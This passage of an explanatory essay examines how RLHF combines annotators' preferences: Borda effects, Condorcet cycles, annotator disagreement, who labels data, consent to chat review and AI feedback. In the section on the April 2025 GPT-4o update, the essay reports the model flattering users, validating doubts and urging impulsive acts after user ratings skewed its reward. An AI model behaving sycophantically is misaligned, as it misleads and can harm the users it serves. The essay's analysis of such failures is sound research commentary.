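The combined model chose the harmful reply a quarter of the time. An annotator who judged only harmlessness could have rejected every harmful reply she saw and still contributed to this model. The other annotators didn't have to disagree with her about harm, because they were asked a different question.

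### Taking the majority first

When several people label the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues cite several projects that did this, treating the minority's labels as noise. Discarding those labels changes the voting rule. In the three-reply example, the remaining labels unanimously favor A over B and C, and B over C. A reward model trained on them ranks A first, even though 45 of the 100 people rank A last.

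The Borda theorem explains why. After the majority vote, every win rate is either zero or one, so a reply's average win rate is the share of its contests that it wins. Ranking candidates by the number of head-to-head contests they win is called the Copeland rule, and it counts A's narrow win over B as much as B's unanimous win over C.

Copeland has one advantage over Borda: if one reply beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, Copeland always ranks it first. Such a reply is called the Condorcet winner, and here it is A. Critics of RLHF consider its failure to choose Condorcet winners a serious flaw.

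In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend current practice against this criticism. They observe that usually at most one person labels each pair. Every win rate in the dataset is then zero or one without any majority vote, so the fitted reward ranks the Condorcet winner first if there is one. They suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well despite its theoretical problems.

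The defence is correct about the labels in the dataset, but they may not match what most people prefer. Suppose the developer asks one randomly chosen person about each of the three pairs. The label on B and C always favours B, while each of the others favours A with a probability of 55%. The possible results are:

| Result in the labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| B beats both other replies | 45% |
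| A beats both other replies | 30% |
| A beats B, B beats C and C beats A | 25% |

A, the group's real Condorcet winner, wins in only 30% of such datasets. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts, so single labels on a thousand similar pairs probably act more like a thousand labels on one pair. That would bring the outcome closer to the Borda result again.

The last row is a Condorcet cycle, and no scores can reproduce it, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Cycles can arise even when every person is consistent. If a third of people rank the replies A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three replies the same score, so the trained model treats them as equally good, although a clear majority prefers one reply to the other in every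 pair.

### Copies and tactical labels

Nobody ranks C, the blunt reply, first, but including it changes the winner. Without C, A beats B by 55 to 45. With C included, B wins under Borda because all 100 people prefer B to C.

C could even be a copy of B with a typo. People would still rank it just below B, so the numbers would stay the same, and adding this slightly worse copy would move B from second place to first. Copies can also lower B's rank. Suppose the blunt reply stays in and the developer adds rewordings of B that people like exactly as much as the original. B wins only half its comparisons with these rewordings, while A wins 55% against them. Once the candidates include nine versions of B, A's Borda score overtakes B's.

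Near-duplicates are common in preference data because the candidate replies usually come from a language model, which tends to give the same few answers in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates, and they describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others. A developer who uses it has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as close. Even with this remedy, the ranking depends partly on which replies the model produced, and annotators don't choose those.

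Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the 55 people who love the joke dishonestly rank the blunt reply above the warm one, the warm reply's Borda score falls from 0.65 to 0.47 and the blunt reply's rises to 0.50. The joke stays at 0.53 and wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In practice, an annotator rarely knows what others will choose or which replies are in contention. Dai and Fleisig consider tactical voting less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the result is a set of scores. Tactical voting would be more plausible on a public website where an organised group could submit thousands of votes.

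### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly a training method can serve people on average. Each person values each reply somewhere between 0 and 1. When comparing two replies, they are more likely to pick the one they value more:

$$P(\text{picks } y \text{ over } z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y) - u(z))\big)$$

Here $u$ is the person's value for a reply and $\eta$ is how sharply their choices follow their values. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\eta$, and their $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty for drift.) A method's distortion is the highest average value any model could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

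The Pell Grant example shows how the loss arises. Suppose 70% of the students are well off. For them, a reply that omits the grant is worth 0.2 and one that mentions it is worth 0. For the other 30%, the values are 0 and 1. With $\eta = 5$, the well-off students choose the reply that omits the grant 73% of the time and the others almost never do, so it wins 51% of all comparisons. But its average value is 0.14, against 0.30 for the reply that mentions the grant, so a model that always gave the winning reply would provide less than half the benefit it could have.

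The worst cases, for large $\eta$, are:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF or DPO, with no limit on drift | At least about $\eta$, and at most on the order of $\eta^2$ |
| RLHF or DPO, with a limit on drift | Grows at least exponentially with $\eta$, and can be unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |

The first row means that some of the loss comes from the labels themselves, since every method has a worst-case distortion of at least 2.5 when $\eta$ is 5. The rest of the loss depends on the method, and one alternative that trains directly on pairwise preferences comes close to the minimum. Limiting drift makes RLHF's distortion worse, partly because the sizes of the rewards then matter as well as their order.

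These are worst cases, and a real population may lose much less. They also assume that one person's benefit can be compared with another's. Many people would accept that a grant matters more to a poor student than a slightly tidier reply does to a rich one. It is harder to say how much weight someone's fury about a joke should get. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

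### Disagreement in real data

The theory suggests that a reward model should at least be less confident about contested pairs. A 95–5 split gives a lead of 2.9, compared with 0.41 for a 60–40 split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether this happens. They obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five.

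Annotators favoured different replies in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the replies contributed in 14% and 24%. Other causes included formatting, ambiguous prompts and how to refuse a request. A pair could have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs separately. Still, most of the disagreement seems to have come from differences in taste or interpretation, and less of it from carelessness.

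The reward models mostly failed to notice it. One model learned to predict scores from 1 to 5 for HelpSteer2 replies, using combined labels. On 500 pairs it hadn't seen, the average gaps between its two predicted scores were:

| Type of pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better reply | 1.57 |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite replies | 1.34 |
| All contested pairs | 1.22 |
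| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

The model's reward gap was somewhat smaller on contested pairs than on agreed ones, but much larger than on pairs people considered equal. Zhang and colleagues report the same general pattern for Bradley–Terry models. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made those models less confident overall, and the implied probability on agreed MultiPref pairs fell from 79% to 67%. The models still didn't reliably distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

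Real reward models handle disagreement worse than the theory predicts. An unrestricted fit would give the preferred reply in a 60–40 split a slightly higher score, but a real reward model has to predict from the text of a new pair whether people would disagree about it. If it has learned that annotators usually like detail, it may score a long reply well above a short one even where half of them would find the long one tedious. A language model trained on those scores will then write long replies for everyone.

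People can also disagree about which reply is best while accepting several. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot replies to questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged three replies to each of 107 prompts and could accept as many as they liked. In one of the paper's illustrations, a chatbot could date the country's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

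For 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more replies each had the approval of at least two of the three participants. Choosing a single winner for each prompt would therefore discard replies that a majority found acceptable. Participants often wrote sensible reasons for accepting the losing replies, for example that one reply balanced moral principle against the risk to someone's career.

The 79% shows that participants accepted replies fairly readily, but it isn't by itself evidence of a shared view about particular replies. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they judged. If each judgement had been independent and random, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Chua and colleagues also found that picking single winners made the first reply look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14, although the second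 had more acceptances in total. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so how the researchers broke ties may explain much of the first reply's lead.

They didn't train a reward model, and a reward model wouldn't necessarily discard the losers. It gives two equally popular replies equal scores, and training on those scores leaves their relative odds unchanged. But the scores still can't show whether people find either reply acceptable, as with the nurse's two bad answers about warfarin.

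### What the score leaves out

Each row of this table describes two situations that can produce the same lead for one reply over another:

| Lost information | One situation | Another situation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The 40% who reject a reply about dosage are the pharmacists. | The 40% are a random mix of annotators. |
| Intensity | The minority finds the winning reply slightly dull. | The minority would lose a university place by following it. |
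| Reasons | People reject a reply because it is false. | People reject it because it is too long. |
| Camps | Everyone wavers between two replies. | Two groups have firm and opposite views. |
| Abstention | People are evenly divided. | Nobody cares, or everybody would refuse both replies. |

A developer could keep some of this information by saving each annotator's label. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement only because the creators of the two datasets had done so. Halpern and colleagues report that under suitable conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out what kinds of people are in the group and how common each kind is. But a reward model that outputs one number per reply can't represent that information.

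### The case for compromise

A chatbot must answer the panicking presenter, and any reply will disappoint someone. The warm reply is a reasonable choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank the joke last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over ones that a narrow majority loves and others strongly dislike. A company that wants one tone for all its customers might deliberately choose Borda.

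Critics sometimes make the Borda rule look worse than it is. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three of five people rank colours blue, red, green and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Borda chooses red, which the paper calls counterintuitive because a majority likes blue best. But red would be a sensible colour for an office the five share, because nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last.

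Preserving disagreement isn't always good. If 40% of annotators wrongly preferred a reply that told patients to stop taking their warfarin, a chatbot still shouldn't give that advice in 40% of conversations. Where there is a right answer, combining judgements can cancel out mistakes, and a model should usually favour the better-supported reply strongly.

The defence is weaker for differences in taste or need. Borda can favour bland replies, because a reply that nobody minds may beat one that many people would find far more useful. Chatbot users also don't have to share a reply the way the five colleagues have to share an office. A student who needs a grant can read about it without anyone else having to. So the need to compromise comes partly from the decision to train one model with one reward, and developers have other options.

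Being outvoted does not in itself violate anyone's consent. Someone who loves the joke and knowingly agreed to the use of her labels has no complaint just because the chatbot learned to be warm instead. She could reasonably object if the developer told users that most people preferred the warm reply to the joke, since only 45% did, although the rewards imply 63%.

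## Whose judgements reach the model

A reward model can only average the labels it receives. In the example of the joke, the warm reply and the blunt one, all 100 imaginary people counted equally. In practice, developers decide whom to hire, what to tell them, which conversations to show them, and whether to add ratings from users or other models. These decisions give some people far more influence than others before any formula combines their labels.

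### Forty contractors

OpenAI found the annotators for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Ouyang and colleagues write that the company wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. OpenAI hired about 40 of them. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen answered an anonymous survey, and about three-quarters of them were under 35.

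Hiring people who agree with the researchers should bring the labels closer to the researchers' views, but it doesn't seem to have made the annotators unusually likely to agree with one another. The screened annotators agreed 73% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, whom OpenAI didn't screen, agreed 77% of the time. This is weak evidence, since the two groups may not have compared the same replies.

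Swapping one contractor for another also made little difference. The researchers split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by annotators whose labels they had been trained on, and 70% of those made by the left-out group. But all the annotators had the same employer and instructions, so the test can't show how a different workforce or different instructions would have changed the model.

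Annotators' judgements depended partly on their instructions. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first while labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed both rules could favour a reply in one phase and reject it in the other, even if her own views stayed the same.

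One of the researchers' instructions to annotators may have affected how InstructGPT answers questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result because too many factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. The annotators who picked cautious replies were applying a standard the researchers had set.

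Customers also influenced the model by supplying most of the prompts. OpenAI used at most 200 prompts from each customer, which stopped a few heavy users from dominating. But for most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's employees, so the early ones tended to have ties to the company. Over 96% of the data was in English.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to the annotators' preferences, which the instructions, the pay and the employer all influenced. They acknowledge that they also aligned it to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They don't claim that annotators, researchers or customers are the right people to ask.

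### Crowdworkers without a definition

Anthropic's project from the same year, by contrast, left crowdworkers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues report that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

Annotators given no definition have more room to apply their own standards, so this method probably gave them more influence than OpenAI's did. Anthropic still shaped the result by choosing the workers. Its researchers spot-checked workers' writing because they thought people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge replies well. They may be right, but this selection favours articulate people who enjoy talking to chatbots.

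Anthropic also set the task, which was to pick the more harmful of two replies in conversations meant to provoke the model. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the other reply, though a worker might have thought both were dreadful.

The 63% measures agreement between workers and researchers, while OpenAI's 73% measures agreement among annotators, so the two figures don't show how much more freedom Anthropic's workers had. Low agreement with researchers could reflect differences in values, careless work or different readings of the question.

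### What outsiders know about current annotators

These two papers are from 2022, and the developers of the leading chatbots have since said much less about who labels their data. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, but not the full instructions that annotators follow or a description of the annotators. NVIDIA is a partial exception, since it released its preference dataset along with details of its vendors and their terms.

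Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported on leaked OpenAI documents about hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the replies. According to the documents, the contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users) and not to present itself as human-like. These are OpenAI's goals, so the contractors' labels should not count as independent evidence that the public wants a less flattering chatbot.

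Other annotators are lawyers, doctors and other professionals who write criteria for judging answers in their fields. A language model can then apply one person's criteria to thousands of replies. If a cardiologist writes that a good answer about chest pain must mention calling an ambulance, she can influence training far more than a crowdworker who chooses between two replies. She may not know whose model she is helping to train, like the Mercor contractor whose managers would refer only to "the client".

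### Training on different people's ratings

Hiring different people matters only if their judgements would change the model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant scored five chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The replies answered prompts about gender, many of which were meant to provoke a bad answer. The researchers paid participants and told them their answers would help train future language models.

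Men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, not distances on the scale.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on different groups' ratings, using equal numbers from each group and seven underlying models. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results:

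| Ratings used in training | Compared with | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | Men's | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals' | Conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
| White participants' | Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |

The differences, measured in percentage points, are modest, but they appeared across the seven models, so the choice of annotators affects the finished model.

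The scores measure how well each model met GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness, so they don't show that liberals are better at teaching it. GPT-4o-mini was itself trained on human feedback, and although its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, experts have standards of their own. If GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to the liberal participants', the model trained on their feedback will score higher even if conservatives prefer the other one. To test that, the researchers would have had to ask each group to judge both models.

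People within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding ten conservatives to a panel would therefore not give it *the* conservative view of a reply.

### How the developer combines the ratings

The researchers' own decisions had larger effects than the choice of group. They trained models on all the toxicity ratings and on several reduced versions, then measured how far toxicity fell compared with a model that had no such training:

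| Treatment of the toxicity ratings | Fall in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 22.9 |
| Keep the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Keep only the first person's rating | 14.6 |
| Keep only replies on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating beat majority voting by 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between women's ratings and men's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. They are probably right, but the table doesn't show that a developer has to preserve disagreement to benefit from it, because averaging the ratings into one number did nearly as well as keeping them all. Unlike a majority vote, an average is still sensitive to a minority. If two people rate a reply 2 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority's rating is 2 but the average is 3.

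The small amount of training data is a simpler explanation for the last row. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 replies, so keeping only the unanimous cases would leave roughly 260. A model trained on so few examples would probably improve less even if the disagreements were pure noise.

The rating scale also made a difference. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to three points, toxicity fell by 22.5 points instead of 24.2, and when they reduced it to two, toxicity fell by 19.8. They did this after collecting the ratings, so the difference came from discarding some of what participants had said, not from participants changing their minds.

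Adding a second goal also reduced the influence of the toxicity ratings. Training a model on toxicity and emotional awareness together cut toxicity by 15.9 points, about a third less than training on toxicity alone. The resulting model was no better at emotional awareness than one trained only on that. The training method mattered even more. With the same combined data, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO cut toxicity by only 2 points. The models were all fairly small and the prompts covered one subject, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

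Participants knew that their ratings would help train models, but nobody could have told them how much influence those ratings would have, because that depended on what the researchers did next.

### The subjects people get to judge

Annotators can influence a model only on the subjects they see. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, examined what three public datasets are about. They sorted 6,501 texts from Anthropic's dataset into seven categories of value by hand, then trained a classifier to sort the rest. When they checked 500 of its decisions, 84% were correct. Some of the results were:

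| Dataset | Knowledge | Practical information | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chosen replies | 33.8% | 31.7% | 1.8% |
| Anthropic, rejected replies | 33.7% | 31.8% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons | 78.2% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 66.6% | 26.5% | 0.2% |

Obi and colleagues describe these as the human values embedded in the data and worry that justice and well-being are underrepresented. But the first two rows are almost identical. If the audit measured what annotators valued, the chosen replies should differ from the rejected ones. It seems to measure what the conversations were about, which is the same for both replies. A question about where to get a flu jab counts as practical information whichever reply the annotator chose.

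The other two datasets provide even less information about annotators' preferences. For WebGPT, the audit used the first answer in each pair, whether or not people preferred it. The answers in the Alpaca dataset came from GPT-4, not from people.

The audit is still useful for showing which subjects a dataset covers. If hardly any conversations concern people's rights, the annotators' views on rights will have little effect on the model, however carefully the developer chose the annotators. But a small share can still include many examples. Anthropic's 1.8% is about 3,000 pairs, which might be enough if they cover varied cases, while WebGPT's 0.04% is only about eight texts.

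Obi and colleagues also found some unpleasant replies marked as chosen. In one case, someone had asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen reply suggested changing the definition of a woman and calling women "Wombo". An annotator may have liked this reply, or the rejected one may have been worse.

### Ratings from users

Chat products often put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and sometimes ask users to choose between two replies. Users have one advantage over paid annotators, because they know what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators could only infer a user's intention from the prompt and might have got it wrong.

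Users also choose when to give a rating, while annotators rate whatever they receive. Someone furious about a refusal may be more likely to leave a rating than someone who got a decent recipe. Users often can't tell whether an answer is right, either. A patient may give a thumbs-up to a reassuring reply about a dose that a pharmacist would immediately reject as too high.

The main developers let ordinary users keep their chats out of training, but usually include them by default. In 2025, OpenAI trained on personal ChatGPT conversations unless people turned off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", but didn't train on business customers' data by default. Google's equivalent setting for Gemini was on by default for adults. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic asked existing users whether it could train on their chats, but the switch in the notice was already on. Someone who just clicked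 "Accept" agreed to training and to Anthropic keeping those chats for up to five years.

Ratings can override these settings. OpenAI's help pages have stated that if someone who has opted out rates a reply, the company may train on the whole conversation. Either a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down can therefore give permission for training, if the user knows about the rule. Many users probably think they are commenting on only one reply. A line beside the button could explain that a rating covers the whole conversation.

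### The flattering update

In April 2025, users' ratings helped to make ChatGPT worse. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. In its May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said that, as well as flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

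According to the post, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. It thought other changes had also contributed to the sycophancy, among them changes to how the model used its memory of earlier chats.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone wants to quit their job to sell ice cream to penguins. The main reward puts an honest reply 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and users' ratings put the flattering reply 0.8 points ahead. If the developer adds the two, the honest reply leads by 0.2. If the developer doubles the weight on users' ratings, the flattering reply leads by 0.6. With equal starting odds and $\beta = 0.2$, the chance of a flattering reply rises from 27% to 95%:

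$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.2/0.2}} \approx 0.27 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.6/0.2}} \approx 0.95$$

No user has changed their mind, and a majority may have preferred flattery all along. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, so the size of the effect here is invented.

Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released it, and later called that the wrong decision. The testers and the users had both given real evidence, and OpenAI decided whose to act on.

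The episode also shows how people can get what they rated highly without having agreed to it. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for their poem hasn't asked for a chatbot that also praises their plan to stop taking their medication. This is an argument against letting users' clicks alone determine how a chatbot behaves in the name of democracy, because a person can enjoy flattery in the moment and still, if asked, prefer a chatbot that doesn't flatter.

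### Strangers reading chats

Part of the Project Lily contractors' job was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. For this they needed to judge real conversations, so the project also affects the users who supply them, often without knowing it. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI first uses another model to remove personal details, but acknowledges that it can miss some. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, though it pointed to a help page after the story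 was published.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, notes that nobody hacked anything and that human rating is a standard part of training, but describes the programme's size and its use of real chats as new. The InstructGPT annotators also rated real customers' prompts, though those customers saw a notice about training whenever they used the model on OpenAI's test page, and OpenAI left out data from customers' own products. A repeated notice is much better evidence that people knew their data could be used for training than a help page they had to find.

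Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have the relevant setting on, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. OpenAI could address much of the complaint against it just by telling its users the same.

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled people about privacy (summarised in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The allegations concern who reads the chats more than whose views shape the model.

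### What accepting the terms permits

In August 2026, OpenAI argued that a plaintiff's claims in a privacy suit fail because she had consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, where it tells users that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

A court may accept that as a matter of contract, but users may not have understood what they were agreeing to, like the parents who agreed to tissue removal at Alder Hey without realising that "tissue" could include whole organs. Contractors are third parties, but someone who accepts disclosure to "third parties" may be thinking of a company that hosts data, not a person reading about their divorce. A user who has seen Google's sentence about human review can't make the same complaint.

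Users who accept the terms also can't consent for other people. They describe their sisters' illnesses and their colleagues' affairs, and those people haven't agreed to the terms. Removing names helps, but the user never had the power to waive these people's claims.

Children raise a different problem because they may lack the capacity to agree. In October 2026, a parent sued OpenAI on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law, and that a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". The parent also asks the court to make OpenAI give up what it gained from the data. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* describes the central claim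 as training on children's data without valid consent. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, OpenAI could not rely on these children's acceptance of the terms, however clear the terms were.

European law makes the company's duty to inform people depend less on consent. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an organisation collecting people's data must tell them about the recipients at the time of collection, even if the recipients couldn't identify anyone. Constantin takes this to mean that the duty applies whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt.

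Even a user who reads the terms in full and agrees to them has consented only to certain uses of their own data, not to how the resulting model behaves.

### When a model does the judging

A developer could avoid many of these problems by replacing annotators with a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic describe how this works. A chatbot writes two replies to a prompt designed to provoke harm. A second model sees both replies with a principle drawn at random from a list, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply, and answers a multiple-choice question about which reply fits better. The label is the probability it gives to reply A, as a share of the total for both options:

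$$\text{label} = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.1, the label is 0.75. The rest of training works much as before, with a reward model that learns to predict these labels.

This gives the people who write the principles a great deal of influence. In the example of the panicking presenter, the judge will probably pick the warm reply if the principle favours the more supportive one, and the blunt reply if it favours the one that wastes less of the user's time. Changing a sentence can quickly reverse thousands of labels. No single InstructGPT contractor had that much power, although the people who wrote the contractors' instructions came close.

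The Anthropic researchers wrote that they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that more people should take part in revising them. The company later involved more people through an experiment with a public constitution, which covered one pair of models. Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance bypasses human disagreement. It can, but a principle can also require a model to present several views on a contested question. Somebody still has to decide which questions count as contested, and that is the deeper difficulty.

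Principles don't settle every comparison. Suppose the judge has to choose the safer of the two replies about warfarin. The principle doesn't specify whether a serious bleed is worse than a stroke, so the judge has to rely on what it learned earlier from medical articles, web forums and perhaps labels by people like the nurse. The people who wrote those texts therefore have some influence on the choice, though they didn't know their writing would help judge a chatbot. So do the earlier annotators whose work trained the judge.

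Anthropic's method also used human labels. It trained the reward model on around 135,000 comparisons by people for helpfulness and around 183,000 comparisons by a model for harmlessness. The people could also affect the harmlessness labels, because in some versions the model that produced them was a chatbot already trained on human feedback about helpfulness.

Using a model as the judge also removes some of the variety among annotators. If one nurse in three misjudges a dose, the other two can outvote her. Asking the same model three times doesn't help much if it has learned something false about the drug, because it will probably make the same mistake each time. Using several different models would help more, unless they had all learned from the same sources.

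### Whose consent is left

AI feedback spares annotators from reading thousands of gruesome replies, so fewer people do distressing work that they may not have properly consented to. If the developer publishes the principles behind the feedback, outsiders can criticise them, which they can't do with secret labelling instructions. The developer also can't easily blame annotators for a bad answer when its own staff wrote the rule and its own model applied it.

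On the paid-work view, the developer bought the labels it used to train the judge, so it may owe the annotators nothing more unless their contracts say otherwise. A defender of informed consent will want to know whether the annotators agreed to this use. On the public authority view, replacing annotators with a model changes little, because neither has the standing to decide for the public. The change may even make that lack of standing easier to see, since whoever wrote the principles can't cite thousands of labels as evidence of public support.

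Questions of consent are harder to answer now that people's judgements can influence a model even when its developer never receives their labels. Suppose the nurse compares replies for a hospital, which promises never to sell her labels and keeps its promise. The hospital uses them to train a model that judges medical answers, then rents that model to Northfield. The insurer uses it to train the chatbot that discourages claims. Her judgements therefore help shape a product she would have refused to work on, even though Northfield has never seen her labels.

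Whether the hospital has wronged her depends on what it told her. If it asked to use her labels only to improve its own helpline, renting out the judge goes beyond her consent, even if the hospital keeps its promise not to sell the labels. If it also told her that other companies might use the model to train theirs, she has a weaker complaint. The original notice could rule this out with one more sentence: "We will not let other companies use models trained on your choices to train their own products." Without that promise, a ban on selling labels still allows other companies to use what a model has learned from them.

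## Methods that keep disagreement in training

Of the 100 people who compared three replies to the panicking presenter, 55 ranked the joke (A) first, the warm reply (B) second and the blunt one (C) third. The other 45 ranked them B, C, A. A single reward puts B first. Other training methods would give everyone A, mix A and B, or give different people different replies. Each makes the developer decide something that standard training leaves implicit, and some need a record of who gave which label.

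### A spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda result for RLHF, also proposed a method called distributional preference learning. Their reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a label favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ is:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y_1)^2+\sigma(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

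Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $z$. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the labels as probable as possible, so a reply that divides people can get a wide curve.

No three single scores can reproduce the percentages in the example, but these curves match all of them to within a quarter of a percentage point:

| Reply | Mean | Standard deviation | Score at the bottom 1% |
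|---|---|---|---|
| A (joke) | 12.6 | 100 | −220 |
| B (warm) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| C (blunt) | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

A developer who ranks the replies by their means would train the chatbot to tell the joke, while one who ranks them by their bottom 1% would train it to give the warm reply. The labels don't determine which ranking to use. The developer can also infer A's wide spread from the labels only because people compared A with both other replies. If they had compared only A and B, a wide curve and a narrow one would have fitted the labels equally well.

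Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the replies rather than from hidden context. With the bell-curve version, the share was 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the two together. The method thus detected missing context without any information that the labels answered two different questions.

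The method also helped against jailbreaks, but only when the researchers judged replies by their low-end scores. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A second version of the method, which spreads probability over a fixed list of scores and was trained on the same labels, preferred it 32% of the time when the researchers used its average score and 13% when they used the bottom 1%. Its accuracy about helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. The gain therefore came from scoring replies cautiously, which learning the spread of scores made possible. This caution suits requests for dangerous instructions, but on a contested subject such as abortion it would favour replies too vague for anyone to dislike.

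### Picking a jury

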